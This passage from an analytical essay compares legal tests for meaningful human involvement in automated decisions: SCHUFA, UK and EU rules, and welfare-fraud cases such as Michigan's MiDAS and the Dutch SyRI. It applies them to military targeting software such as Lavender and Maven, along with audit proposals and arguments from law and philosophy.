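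The ruling's reach is uncertain. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The CJEU took that finding from the German court and did not say how often an outcome must follow a score for the ruling to apply.

Still, the test can separate some of the civilian systems from others. Judges in Dane County who saw a recommendation for cash bail imposed it only 52 per cent of the time, which is far from "almost all cases". The Dutch childcare benefits model is closer to SCHUFA, because its selection of a family was enough to stop the payments. (The GDPR would not cover a criminal court's bail decisions, which come under a separate EU directive.)

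### Meaningful involvement in British law

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, produced the decision.

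The Act restricts such decisions less than Article 22 does. An organisation may generally make them if it tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data regulator, describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

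Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) makes the test more specific. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the data behind the result, and have the authority to change that result. The review has to happen in every case, before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, and neither is having designed the system or typed in the data. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

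Organisations can mistakenly believe that they meet this standard and that their people make the decisions. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated hiring decisions without realising it.

The British test and the SCHUFA test can also give different results. A caseworker might study 100 files carefully and agree with the software on 98 of them because the software is very good. A colleague might barely look at the files but overrule the software on 30 at random to appear independent. Judged by agreement rates alone, only the careful caseworker would seem to depend on the score. The ICO's criteria give the more sensible answer, but they require evidence of how each person worked, which is harder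 to get than a count of outcomes.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 applies a functional test to welfare offices but a much weaker, formal test to the intelligence services. An intelligence service's decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision is therefore not entirely automated if an analyst could have rejected the result, even if the analyst never rejects any.

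The functional test applies to police forces, but an exemption lets them omit the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security or preventing crime. A person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Reconsidering afterwards can work for a flag on a police file, which an officer can remove the next day, but it could not work for a strike, because a strike can't be undone.

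### What the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Police can therefore use a tool to help evaluate a suspect whom witnesses have named, but not to pick people out of a database just because they resemble past offenders. Forecasts of where crime will happen are also allowed under the ban because they do not assess individuals.

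Developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in law enforcement, must make human oversight possible. The overseer must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. The Act also explicitly requires the overseer to remain aware of automation bias.

Only the ban is in force, and it has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the compliance site Agent Liability EU. The high-risk duties were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the timetable a few days before that. The National Law Review and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement. Until then, a European police force can use a risk score without following the Act's oversight rules, though data protection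 law still applies.

Neither the ban nor the oversight duty covers AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police in the EU may not use a man's phone contacts and movements alone to predict that he will commit a crime, but an army in the same country could use much the same data to nominate him for attack without breaching the Act. According to the Act's preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. Relying on international law here is reasonable only if its rules cover recommendation software in similar detail.

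### Military rules written for weapons

Existing military policy on AI mostly regulates weapons and does not yet treat advice as the decision. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those with built-in software that points out targets to an operator. But it governs weapon systems, and Maven is a platform for intelligence and planning, so software that produces a list of targets for crews to attack with ordinary bombs does not need the senior officials' approval.

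International talks have a similar limit. Since 2013, governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) quotes the working definition from November 2024, under which such a weapon can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening. Lavender, as journalists describe it, would meet only the first half of that definition, because it does not attack anyone.

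Blanchard and Bruun pointed out in 2025 that the expert group conducting these talks has a mandate limited to technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons. How governments define an autonomous weapon will therefore largely determine whether any resulting rules affect decision-support systems.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but Blanchard and Bruun say it is unclear how far this duty covers decision-support systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it covers them if they are part of a weapon platform or influence how forces use their weapons. On that reading, an army would have to review Gospel or Maven before using it.

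Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that regulators should look beyond autonomous weapons. They challenge the assumption that decision-support tools are harmless because they only assist people. Using the reported Israeli systems as a case study, they argue that software increasingly identifies, selects and nominates targets, which can restrict or even exclude human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. In her own paper, Dorsey adds that officials often treat errors in decision support as unimportant because they expect a person to catch them.

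Blanchard and Bruun, who work at SIPRI, accept that decision support can become a "de facto" autonomous weapon if the operator passively approves whatever it recommends. They set out three options for governments:

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons | Diplomats can use a decade of work on human control | Covers only the systems most like weapons, or makes the talks too broad to be useful |
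| Start a separate process for decision support | Room for issues such as surveillance, human rights and lessons from civilian AI | Takes time and expertise, and may produce rules that conflict with those for weapons |
| Take no specific approach and rely on general work on military AI | Flexible, and covers many uses | Likely to produce only general principles |

They recommend that governments consider a separate process but conclude that the choice depends on political will. UN General Assembly debates on military AI and a series of international summits already provide the general route, so governments will end up with the third option if they do nothing.

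Conflicting rules are a greater risk when the same equipment can change category. If a treaty regulated autonomous weapons strictly and decision support loosely, an army could move an autonomous weapon into the looser category by adding an approval button. This is the military version of the gap that worried the CJEU. A functional definition would close the gap by treating a system as autonomous whenever the approval makes no real difference, but inspectors would then need to know how officers use the system, which armies usually keep secret.

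### Applying the SCHUFA test to a target list

The GDPR does not apply to national security, so no court will decide a targeting case under Article 22. The comparison is therefore hypothetical, but the roles match well. The intelligence unit that runs the software corresponds to SCHUFA, the officer who approves the target to the bank, and the man on the list to the borrower. The IDF also argues, much as SCHUFA did, that its tools supply information and that people make the decisions.

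A high approval rate alone would not show dependence, so it would be more informative to compare rejections with known errors. Suppose one name in ten on a list is wrong, the rate reported for Lavender, and officers reject two names in every 100. Even if both rejections are correct, the officers have approved eight people in every 100 who should not have been on the list. This would show that the review misses most errors, but not why.

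A change in the threshold is a better test of whether officers depend on the list. For example, a strict threshold might produce 100 names, 90 of them fighters, and lowering it might add another 100, only 50 of them fighters. Officers with independent evidence who approve 95 per cent of the fighters and 20 per cent of the civilians would approve about 88 of the original names and 58 of the added ones. If they instead approve about 88 of the added names too, they are following the list rather than the evidence. An army could run this check on its own records without knowing for certain who was a fighter, as long as it knew that the added names were less likely to be fighters.

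Other evidence could come from records and experiments.

| Evidence | Result that would suggest heavy dependence | Public record on Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates at different thresholds | Officers approve weak names as readily as strong ones | No figures |
| Logs of what officers looked at | They opened nothing except the software's output | Sources describe a check of the target's sex; the IDF says analysts must examine each lead independently |
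| Known errors planted in the list | Officers approve most of them | No published test |
| The same cases with the recommendation hidden | Officers approve far fewer | No published test |

If the reported 20-second checks were typical, Lavender's output would probably count as the decision about who was a fighter. The checks would also fail the ICO's criteria, because checking a person's sex does not involve considering the data behind the score. If analysts followed the IDF's written rules, the review would probably satisfy both tests. Under the rule for British intelligence services, the difference between the two accounts would not matter, because the officers had an opportunity to say no in both.

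Functional tests establish who made a decision, not whether that person had accurate information, so passing one would not make a strike lawful or correct. The analysts who reviewed the school in Minab could have spent an hour on its file, with full authority to remove it as a target, and still have approved it because the record was out of date.

### What the commander weighs

A serious objection to the whole comparison is that a commander has to decide much more than a score can cover. A bank uses a credit score to answer roughly the question it has to decide, whether the borrower will repay. A commander must judge not only whether a man belongs to an armed group, but also whether the attack serves a military purpose, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether another time or weapon would spare more people. A membership score includes none of these other judgements,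 so it cannot be the decision to attack.

Dorsey agrees that proportionality requires human judgement and that a calculation cannot replace it. The objection also gets some support from the 2021 war in Gaza, where Aviv Kochavi said the army attacked about half of the targets its machine produced. If commanders weighed each case and rejected many, it would be wrong to say that the outcome followed the recommendation "in almost all cases". But they may instead have run out of time or aircraft to attack the rest.

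An attack on a person involves at least two decisions, one about whether he is a lawful target and another about whether to strike him. A commander can make the second with great care while accepting the software's answer to the first, and any error in that answer carries into the second decision. Suppose a commander thinks that killing a certain fighter would justify at most five civilian deaths, and expects a strike to kill three, so the strike seems acceptable. If there is only a 60 per cent chance that the man is a fighter, the expected military gain would justify at most three deaths, and the expected civilian toll rises to 3.4 because he may be a civilian himself. By the same standard, the commander should now refuse. The law sets no such ratio, and the figures only illustrate how a doubtful identification can undermine a careful judgement about proportionality.

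The weighing of civilian harm against military advantage may also have happened in advance. Dorsey describes the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths that armies use in assessing strikes, as part of a wider habit of turning legal judgements into numbers. The reported Israeli allowance of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative may be an example. If officers applied it as a standing rule, much of the proportionality assessment was settled once the software labelled a man a junior operative. The IDF says it assesses every target individually, and if it does, this concern does not apply.

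Under international humanitarian law, the duty to verify targets can extend beyond the person who gives final approval. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An officer who lowers an AI system's threshold for flagging targets to fill the day's list has arguably helped to plan the attacks that follow, even though someone else approves each one. It is much less clear whether the duty extends to the engineers who chose the training data.

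## How mistakes are found, contested and repaired

When a welfare office wrongly accuses someone of fraud, five steps can help to put the mistake right. The office tells the person about the accusation (notice) and explains it (reasons). The person asks someone else to decide the case again (appeal), which they cannot do if they have not heard of the accusation or do not understand it. An outside body checks a batch of decisions (independent audit), which can find errors even if the person affected does nothing. Finally, the government pays for the harm it caused (compensation).

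### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan opened its Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to process unemployment benefits and detect fraud. The state was short of money after the recession. The state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors thought the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

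MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records. If they differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with a ten-day deadline. One question, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits. If the claimant chose certain answers or did not reply, the software recorded a finding of fraud. The claimant then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final.

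Claimants could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, a state commission and the courts, but many never got that far. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice, so people could not appeal in time. The agency was demanding more than $8,000 from Teddy Broe, who later sued. He wrote to it nine months after it had ruled against him and said he had not received its earlier messages.

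A prompt protest did not always stop the state from taking money. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He protested in time, but the state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. In September the agency considered the information he had sent, declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

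The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and rechecked old ones with the US Department of Labor. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged as fraud. It found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent of those reviewed.

That figure should not be applied to every case, because the first review concentrated on findings the computer had made alone. The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had been involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 47.5 per cent of the first 14,454. Staff may have caught some of the software's errors, though the two sets of cases may also have differed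 in other ways. In 72 per cent of the reversals in the second review, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual income.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that publication of the 93 per cent figure prompted Congressman Sander Levin to call for a review of all the automated findings, and the agency then promised one. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that by August 2017 the agency had examined more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed, and had reversed about 44,000 of them.

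Compensation took much longer. Bauserman, Broe and others sued the agency in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, because claimants had only six months to act. In 2022 it ruled that the remaining claimants could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution, reasoning that a right without a remedy is not a right. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a claim.

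In October 2022, Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement (State of Michigan, 2022), which a judge approved in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared the money, an average of roughly $6,700 each before lawyers' fees. Carr estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, some of whom lost their homes or went bankrupt. Most of the people accused could get back what the agency had taken but received nothing from the settlement.

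In a separate case against individual officials, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because no clearly established law forbade what they had allegedly done. The appeal process had failed many claimants, but it helped the supervisors avoid liability because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and had a right to appeal before they lost any money.

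### Explanations that people can use

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch system that combined government records to find possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It could use 17 categories of data. A person received points for each sign of possible fraud, with more points for rarer signs, and a total above a threshold could lead to a "risk report". Officials could keep the report for two years and tell the police about it on request, but they had no duty to tell the person.

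The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government would not disclose the risk model, even to them, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. So the judges could not check the government's claim that the model was a simple decision tree, or rule out discrimination in the "problem districts" where it had been used. Officials checked for false positives, but the judges found this insufficient because outsiders could not see how officials made the final selection. The government did not appeal, according to the campaign group Privacy First.

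The court objected that the secrecy around SyRI made errors too hard to find and contest, though it did not find that the system had wrongly flagged anyone. It suggested that other legal safeguards might have made up for the secrecy. This matters for armies because they have an even stronger reason to keep their models secret.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what a useful explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The credit company told her only that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. This information suggested that her credit was good, according to the court in Vienna.

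An expert appointed by that court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave to each fact about CK, and other people's scores for comparison. The EU judges required a simpler explanation of which of her data the company had used and how, in terms she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different facts would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

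If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule against disclosing such secrets. An Austrian court had ruled for CK in October 2019, but the process was so slow that she was still trying to enforce that decision more than five years later.

An explanation like this would have exposed many of the mistakes in Michigan. A claimant who learned that the agency had spread a quarter's wages evenly across every week could have replied with the dates he had worked.

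### What remains after a strike

Most of these protections are missing in targeting. Armies sometimes warn civilians to leave an area, but they cannot tell a man they suspect him and invite him to reply, because a real fighter would hide. The evidence is usually classified, and the man may not survive the strike to contest it.

Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist to whom the American Skynet programme gave a high score, sued the US government in 2017 over his treatment. A federal judge dismissed his claims the next year because he had not plausibly shown that he was on a list of people to be killed, something only the government could have confirmed.

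Investigations after a strike can also leave survivors with no answer. Barakat, who lost an arm in the 2019 strike near Barisha in Syria, said he and the two friends who died were labourers on their way home. Their vehicle was about 300 metres from the compound under attack. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after the American public broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

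Shabibi notes that Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book. Barakat had therefore made his claim without knowing that software had first detected the vehicle. He could not ask what else the ground commander had seen, or whether anyone had tried to find out who was inside. He depended on the military to investigate itself, whereas Bauserman could at least take the agency to court.

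Payments to survivors also depend on the military. The American law that lets foreigners claim for damage caused by US forces excludes damage from combat. The Pentagon may make condolence payments without admitting fault, and Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for them, but the Pentagon made none in 2020. Even a generous payment policy would not help people whose account the military does not accept.

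Legal reviews of new weapons take place before anyone is harmed, but it is disputed whether they must cover decision-support software. A review could stop an army from adopting a system that makes too many errors, but it cannot correct a mistake about a particular person, and it goes out of date if developers retrain the model or officers lower the threshold. The International Committee of the Red Cross also recommends reviews after operations, and says armies should retest or suspend an AI system if its reliability or legality is in doubt.

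### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent civilian harm and investigate it more consistently. Under the plan, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would provide expertise and commands would have their own specialists. Staff cuts at the centre have left the programme much weaker and reportedly halted its work on the no-strike lists. The Pentagon has still not published its inquiry into the Minab strike.

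In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (July 2026), Brian Hudson points out that no rule makes the military suspend a targeting system after it contributes to serious civilian harm. He compares this with the "error budget" that software companies use. When a service fails more often than an agreed limit, engineers stop releasing new versions until they have fixed the problem. Hudson wants Congress to set a similar rule for the military. After credible evidence of grave harm, the military would have to suspend the system for comparable missions, let independent reviewers examine the data and approvals, and publicly explain what part the system played.

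An enemy might try to trigger a suspension with false reports or by hiding among civilians, so the rule would need a quick way to test the evidence. Suspending the software could also do harm if officers then used a less accurate manual process. These are reasons to suspend only the function that may be at fault. If outdated records caused the error, for example, the military could stop taking targets from that database and keep using the software that looks for civilians.

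A defence bill drafted by the House Armed Services Committee would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and recommendations to attack. This would fill part of the gap left by rules written for weapons, but the bill would not require a pause or a public explanation after a disaster.

### The double black box

Deeks's "double black box" describes a secret military operation that uses software even insiders may not understand. In criminal justice, usually only the software is hidden. Loomis could not find out how Northpointe weighed his answers, but he knew that the score existed, could check his answers and heard the judge's reasons in court. A judge who wanted to examine the formula could order the company to show it in confidence. The EU now requires roughly this when a company claims a trade secret.

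Investigators need information about both the military operation and the model, because disclosing one does not explain the other. Even with the Pentagon's whole file on Barisha, they might not know how often Maven mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. Publishing Maven's code and test results would not tell them which strikes had used it, because the number of such strikes remains classified. Few people are likely to have both the security clearance to examine the operation and the technical skill to examine the model.

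The reasons for secrecy differ too. A company that discloses its formula may lose customers. If an army reveals which phone habits it looks for, it may lose its ability to find fighters, and an informant may be killed. Military secrecy therefore deserves more protection. This justifies hiding the features a model uses and the sources behind it, but not every fact about how well it works. If an army disclosed that its officers had wrongly approved one civilian in five as a target last year, that would not help a fighter avoid detection.

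### Detention as a middle case

An army may capture a suspect on much the same evidence it would use to kill him, but after a capture it can still discover that it was wrong. The Fourth Geneva Convention requires reviews roughly every six months for civilians whom an army interns for security reasons. Prisoners of war do not get such reviews. The law for conflicts with armed groups does not address such reviews, according to Deeks, but the United States set up periodic ones for the people it held in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantánamo.

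Suppose an army detains 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and each review frees 30 per cent of those still wrongly held. After four reviews, or about two years, 24 people are still wrongly held. If the army had instead attacked everyone who passed a single review of the same quality, it would have attacked 70 people by mistake. Repeated reviews help only if they bring in new information. Detention makes this possible because interrogators can question the detainee, his family can produce documents, and a criminal investigation may uncover more about him.

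Prediction software could make these reviews better or worse. Deeks considers the objection that a score is based on what similar people have done, although the law allows detention only for a person's own activities. She replies that judges already generalise from earlier cases, that a reliable score might support release, and that a person making the final decision can consider things the software misses, such as remorse. Her reply is stronger for release than for detention, because if the only evidence against a man is that he resembles known fighters, a more accurate comparison still does not show what he did.

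She raises the possibility of releasing detainees with low scores unless an official makes a compelling case for holding them. This would put the burden on whoever wants to continue the detention. MiDAS instead put the burden on claimants, who were treated as guilty of fraud if they did nothing. Israeli officers reportedly received sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, which also made it easier to accept the lists than to question them.

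| Step | Unemployment fraud in Michigan | Military detention | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Letters and online messages, which some people never received | The man knows he is a prisoner but may not know about a score | None before the strike |
| Reasons | Vague at first, clearer on appeal | Perhaps a summary, with some evidence withheld | None for the person attacked |
| Appeal | To the agency, a judge and the courts | Periodic review, often by the military itself | None beforehand; survivors may file a claim |
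| Independent audit | State auditor and federal officials | Possible while the man is in custody | Rare, and usually secret |
| Compensation | Refunds, and damages for some | Release, but seldom payment | Payment at the military's discretion |

### Checks that would not warn the enemy

An army could adopt several civilian safeguards without revealing whom it is looking for. The explanation the EU judges described could go to the reviewing analyst instead of the suspect. If the software shows that one change of phone put a man's score over the threshold, the analyst knows to check who was using that phone.

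Sample audits would show how many errors get past the analysts. Before any attack, a separate team with security clearance could take a random sample of approved targets and check them against sources the first reviewers had not used. If the team found 20 mistakes among 200 targets, the true error rate would probably lie between 6 and 15 per cent. A sample of 200 would be about as informative for a list of 37,000 targets as for a list of 2,000, so the audit would not have to grow with the software's output. The sample should include targets that nobody has questioned, because in Michigan the cases that nobody had questioned contained tens of thousands of errors.

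Planting known errors is a more direct way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security software adds fake images of weapons to some X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. An army could similarly add invented people to a target list, or give a known school an outdated military label. Suppose analysts catch 15 of 60 planted errors, or 25 per cent. If they also catch 30 real errors, the list probably contained about 120 real errors, and about 90 are still on it. This estimate assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The system would also have to block every planted entry from reaching the people who launch attacks.

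Override logs would record what the software recommended, what material the officer opened, how long the review took and why the officer accepted or rejected the result. In Michigan, lawyers discovered that the state could not produce evidence for MiDAS's accusations. A good log would ensure that the army could produce its evidence after a strike, and the log could stay classified. But commanders should not use it only to count rejections, because officers who expect to answer for overrides but not approvals will learn to agree with the software. Investigators should therefore sample both overrides and approvals and compare them with what the army later learns.

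The army could then publish error rates after a delay, perhaps a year. It would have to choose the figures carefully, because publishing the share of fighters a system misses might encourage an enemy, and a breakdown by phone use or travel could reveal which signals the model uses. The share of approved targets that auditors found to be civilians, or the share of planted errors that analysts missed, would reveal much less. A high figure would embarrass the army and might help enemy propaganda, but embarrassment is not a military reason to keep it secret.

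None of these checks would give the person on the list a chance to answer, so they would only partly replace notice and appeal. They also require that someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearance, see the full results. After Barisha, the military itself decided whether to release the second review. To keep it from deciding whether to release error rates, Congress would have to set the publication date in law.

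## What changes when the consequence is killing

Armies can borrow checks from courts and welfare offices only if a wrongful strike is similar enough to a wrongful jailing or a false accusation of fraud. Strikes differ in at least four ways. Nobody can reverse a death. Soldiers may attack people for their role in an armed group, whereas courts punish people for what they have done. A score that compares a man with other people may be too weak a basis for killing him, even if it is good enough for deciding whom to investigate. And if an army leaves a real fighter alone, he may kill someone.

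### Whether death is a different kind of loss

A person who spends ten years in prison for someone else's crime does not get those years back. In that sense a wrongful sentence is also irreversible, and a wrongful killing differs only in being a larger loss. An army could then account for the difference by giving wrongful killings a very large weight when it sets its targeting threshold.

In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a mandatory death penalty. According to the leading opinion, death differs in kind from any prison sentence, however long, so a court needs more reliable grounds for imposing it. American capital cases have a separate sentencing hearing and appeals that can last decades, but Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4.1 per cent of people sentenced to death are innocent. Courts had exonerated only 117 of the 7,482 people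 sentenced between 1973 and 2004, or 1.6 per cent. Exonerations fall short of the estimate partly because lawyers and courts put much less effort into a case once the prisoner no longer faces execution.

A wrongly convicted prisoner who is still alive can find a new witness, ask for a DNA test and keep writing to lawyers. Death removes the person with the most reason to get the mistake corrected, which makes killing different in kind from other consequences for any system that relies on correcting its errors later. Suppose a review before action catches half of an agency's mistakes, and appeals afterwards correct half of the rest. Out of 100 mistakes, a welfare office leaves 25 uncorrected. An army with an equally good review leaves 50, because an appeal cannot reverse a death. To leave only 25, the army's review would have to catch 75.

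Police shootings are closer to targeting because no trial comes first. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer had shot an unarmed 15-year-old running away from a burglary. The officer had good grounds to arrest the boy, but the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough to justify killing him. Police may shoot a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe that he threatens death or serious injury. The court therefore required evidence of danger as well as evidence of a crime, but it did not require more certainty than an arrest does, since probable cause is the standard for both.

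The death of Jean Charles de Menezes in London in July 2005 resembles the errors reported in Gaza. Police were watching a block of flats linked to a suspect in the previous day's failed bombings. De Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, lived in another flat in the building. Officers followed him onto an underground train and shot him in the head because they believed he was about to set off a bomb. They had followed the wrong man because of his address, much as the Israeli army reportedly targeted the wrong house because of a borrowed phone. A jury later convicted the police force of endangering the public, though prosecutors charged no individual officer.

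The London officers who shot de Menezes feared that a delay of seconds would kill everyone in the carriage. Those deaths would also have been irreversible, so irreversibility alone cannot settle whether to shoot. It is a reason to wait and check whenever waiting would do little harm. A planned strike on a man at home usually leaves more time to check than those officers thought they had, although the man gets no more chance to defend himself against the suspicion than de Menezes did.

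### Membership instead of conduct

Susser (2021), in *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption*, argues that person-based predictive policing fails to respect people as individuals because it treats them as likely offenders when they resemble past offenders in age, work history or friends. About 13 per cent of the people on Chicago's list had never been charged with a violent crime. Susser would give such tools to counsellors and social workers, whose first duty is to the person flagged, instead of to police, whose duty is to protect the public from that person.

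The law of war partly resolves this objection. A soldier who has never fired a shot is a lawful target even while asleep in barracks, because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces. The attack does not punish him or imply that he did anything wrong. Similarly, a man who really is a fighter in an armed group cannot complain that the army attacked him for belonging to it, but this applies only if the army has established that he belongs.

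In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a test for who counts as a member of an armed group in war. Under its *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, a person is a member only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his lasting role in the group is to prepare, carry out or command acts of fighting. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight counts even before his first battle. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists do not count unless they also fight, and neither do people who buy, smuggle or make weapons outside a particular operation. They remain civilians, and an army may attack them only while they take a direct part in hostilities. They could still be killed if they are near a lawful target when it is hit.

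The United States uses a broader test, which *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts with the ICRC's. The military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, share the view that an army may attack any member of an organised armed group, whatever his job, except medical and religious staff. The table shows how the two views treat people who are not taking part in fighting at the time.

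| Person | Red Cross test | Any-member view |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter at home between battles | May be attacked | May be attacked |
| Trained recruit who has not yet fought | May be attacked | May be attacked |
| Full-time bookkeeper in the armed wing | Protected | May be attacked |
| Clerk in a civil ministry run by the same movement | Protected | Protected |

The same list can therefore have two error rates. Suppose software names 1,000 people. Of these, 900 belong to a group's armed wing, but 200 of those 900 keep accounts or do other work unconnected with fighting. The error rate is 10 per cent on the American view and 30 per cent on the ICRC's. More data cannot resolve this difference, because it comes from different readings of the law. The civil defence workers whom Lavender reportedly flagged would probably count as errors on both views, because they worked outside the armed wing.

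The ICRC also limits how an army may decide who is a member of an armed group. The army cannot rely on loose affiliation or family ties alone, or on any other test prone to mistakes or abuse. It can rely on uniforms, certain weapons or conclusive behaviour, such as repeated fighting that shows a lasting role. So it may not treat a man as a fighter just because his brother is one. It is less clear whether software may use a brother's membership as one clue among many. If it may, the army still has to show that the clues together reliably separate fighters from civilians.

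Another passage counts directly against predicting who will fight. The ICRC rejected letting an army attack civilians between fights, even those who repeatedly join in without becoming members of an armed group. It thought an army could not reliably tell whether such a person had fought repeatedly and still intended to fight, so attacks on that basis would inevitably kill people by mistake. To argue that phone records and drone video now make this judgement possible, supporters of targeting software would need evidence that it is accurate, and no army has published any.

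The American law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes doubt that membership still separates war from criminal justice as clearly as it once did. In *Targeted Warfare: Individuating Enemy Responsibility* (2013), they argue that armies used to identify enemies as a group, mostly by uniform, but now have to justify attacking or detaining particular people by what those people have done. Officers preparing a strike on a named man assemble a file on him and ask others to approve it, which is more like the work of a court than of a battlefield. Deeks expected armies fighting groups without uniforms to borrow from police software because they also need to establish who each person is.

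If Issacharoff and Pildes are right, an army that targets people for belonging to an armed group takes on some of a court's duty to prove its case. Software such as Lavender, as journalists describe it, names individuals, as this kind of war requires, but selects them because they resemble members of a group. Until someone finds evidence of his role, a man on such a list is in much the same position as a man on Chicago's list.

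### Whether a score is evidence about one person

A puzzle about trials, described by the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen in 1977, helps to explain what is missing. Of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo, 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, with no other evidence. In a civil case, the claimant has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and there is a 50.1 per cent chance that this person did not pay. The organisers therefore seem entitled to win. They could then sue all 1,000 spectators on the same evidence and win every time, although 499 had paid.

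If 99 per cent of the 1,000 had climbed the fence, rather than 50.1 per cent, many people would still object to a verdict against one of them when nobody had seen him climb and nothing about him suggested that he had. The low percentage therefore doesn't fully explain the objection.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, tried to explain the objection in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). In her example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night, and six of the ten taxis in town belong to the Red Cab company. There is a 60 per cent chance that Red Cab was responsible, but Thomson thought this should not be enough to hold the company liable. A witness who says the taxi looked red offers a different kind of evidence, because the colour of the taxi helped to cause the testimony. The number of red taxis in town has no such connection with the accident, so a court that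 relied on it alone would reach the right verdict only by luck.

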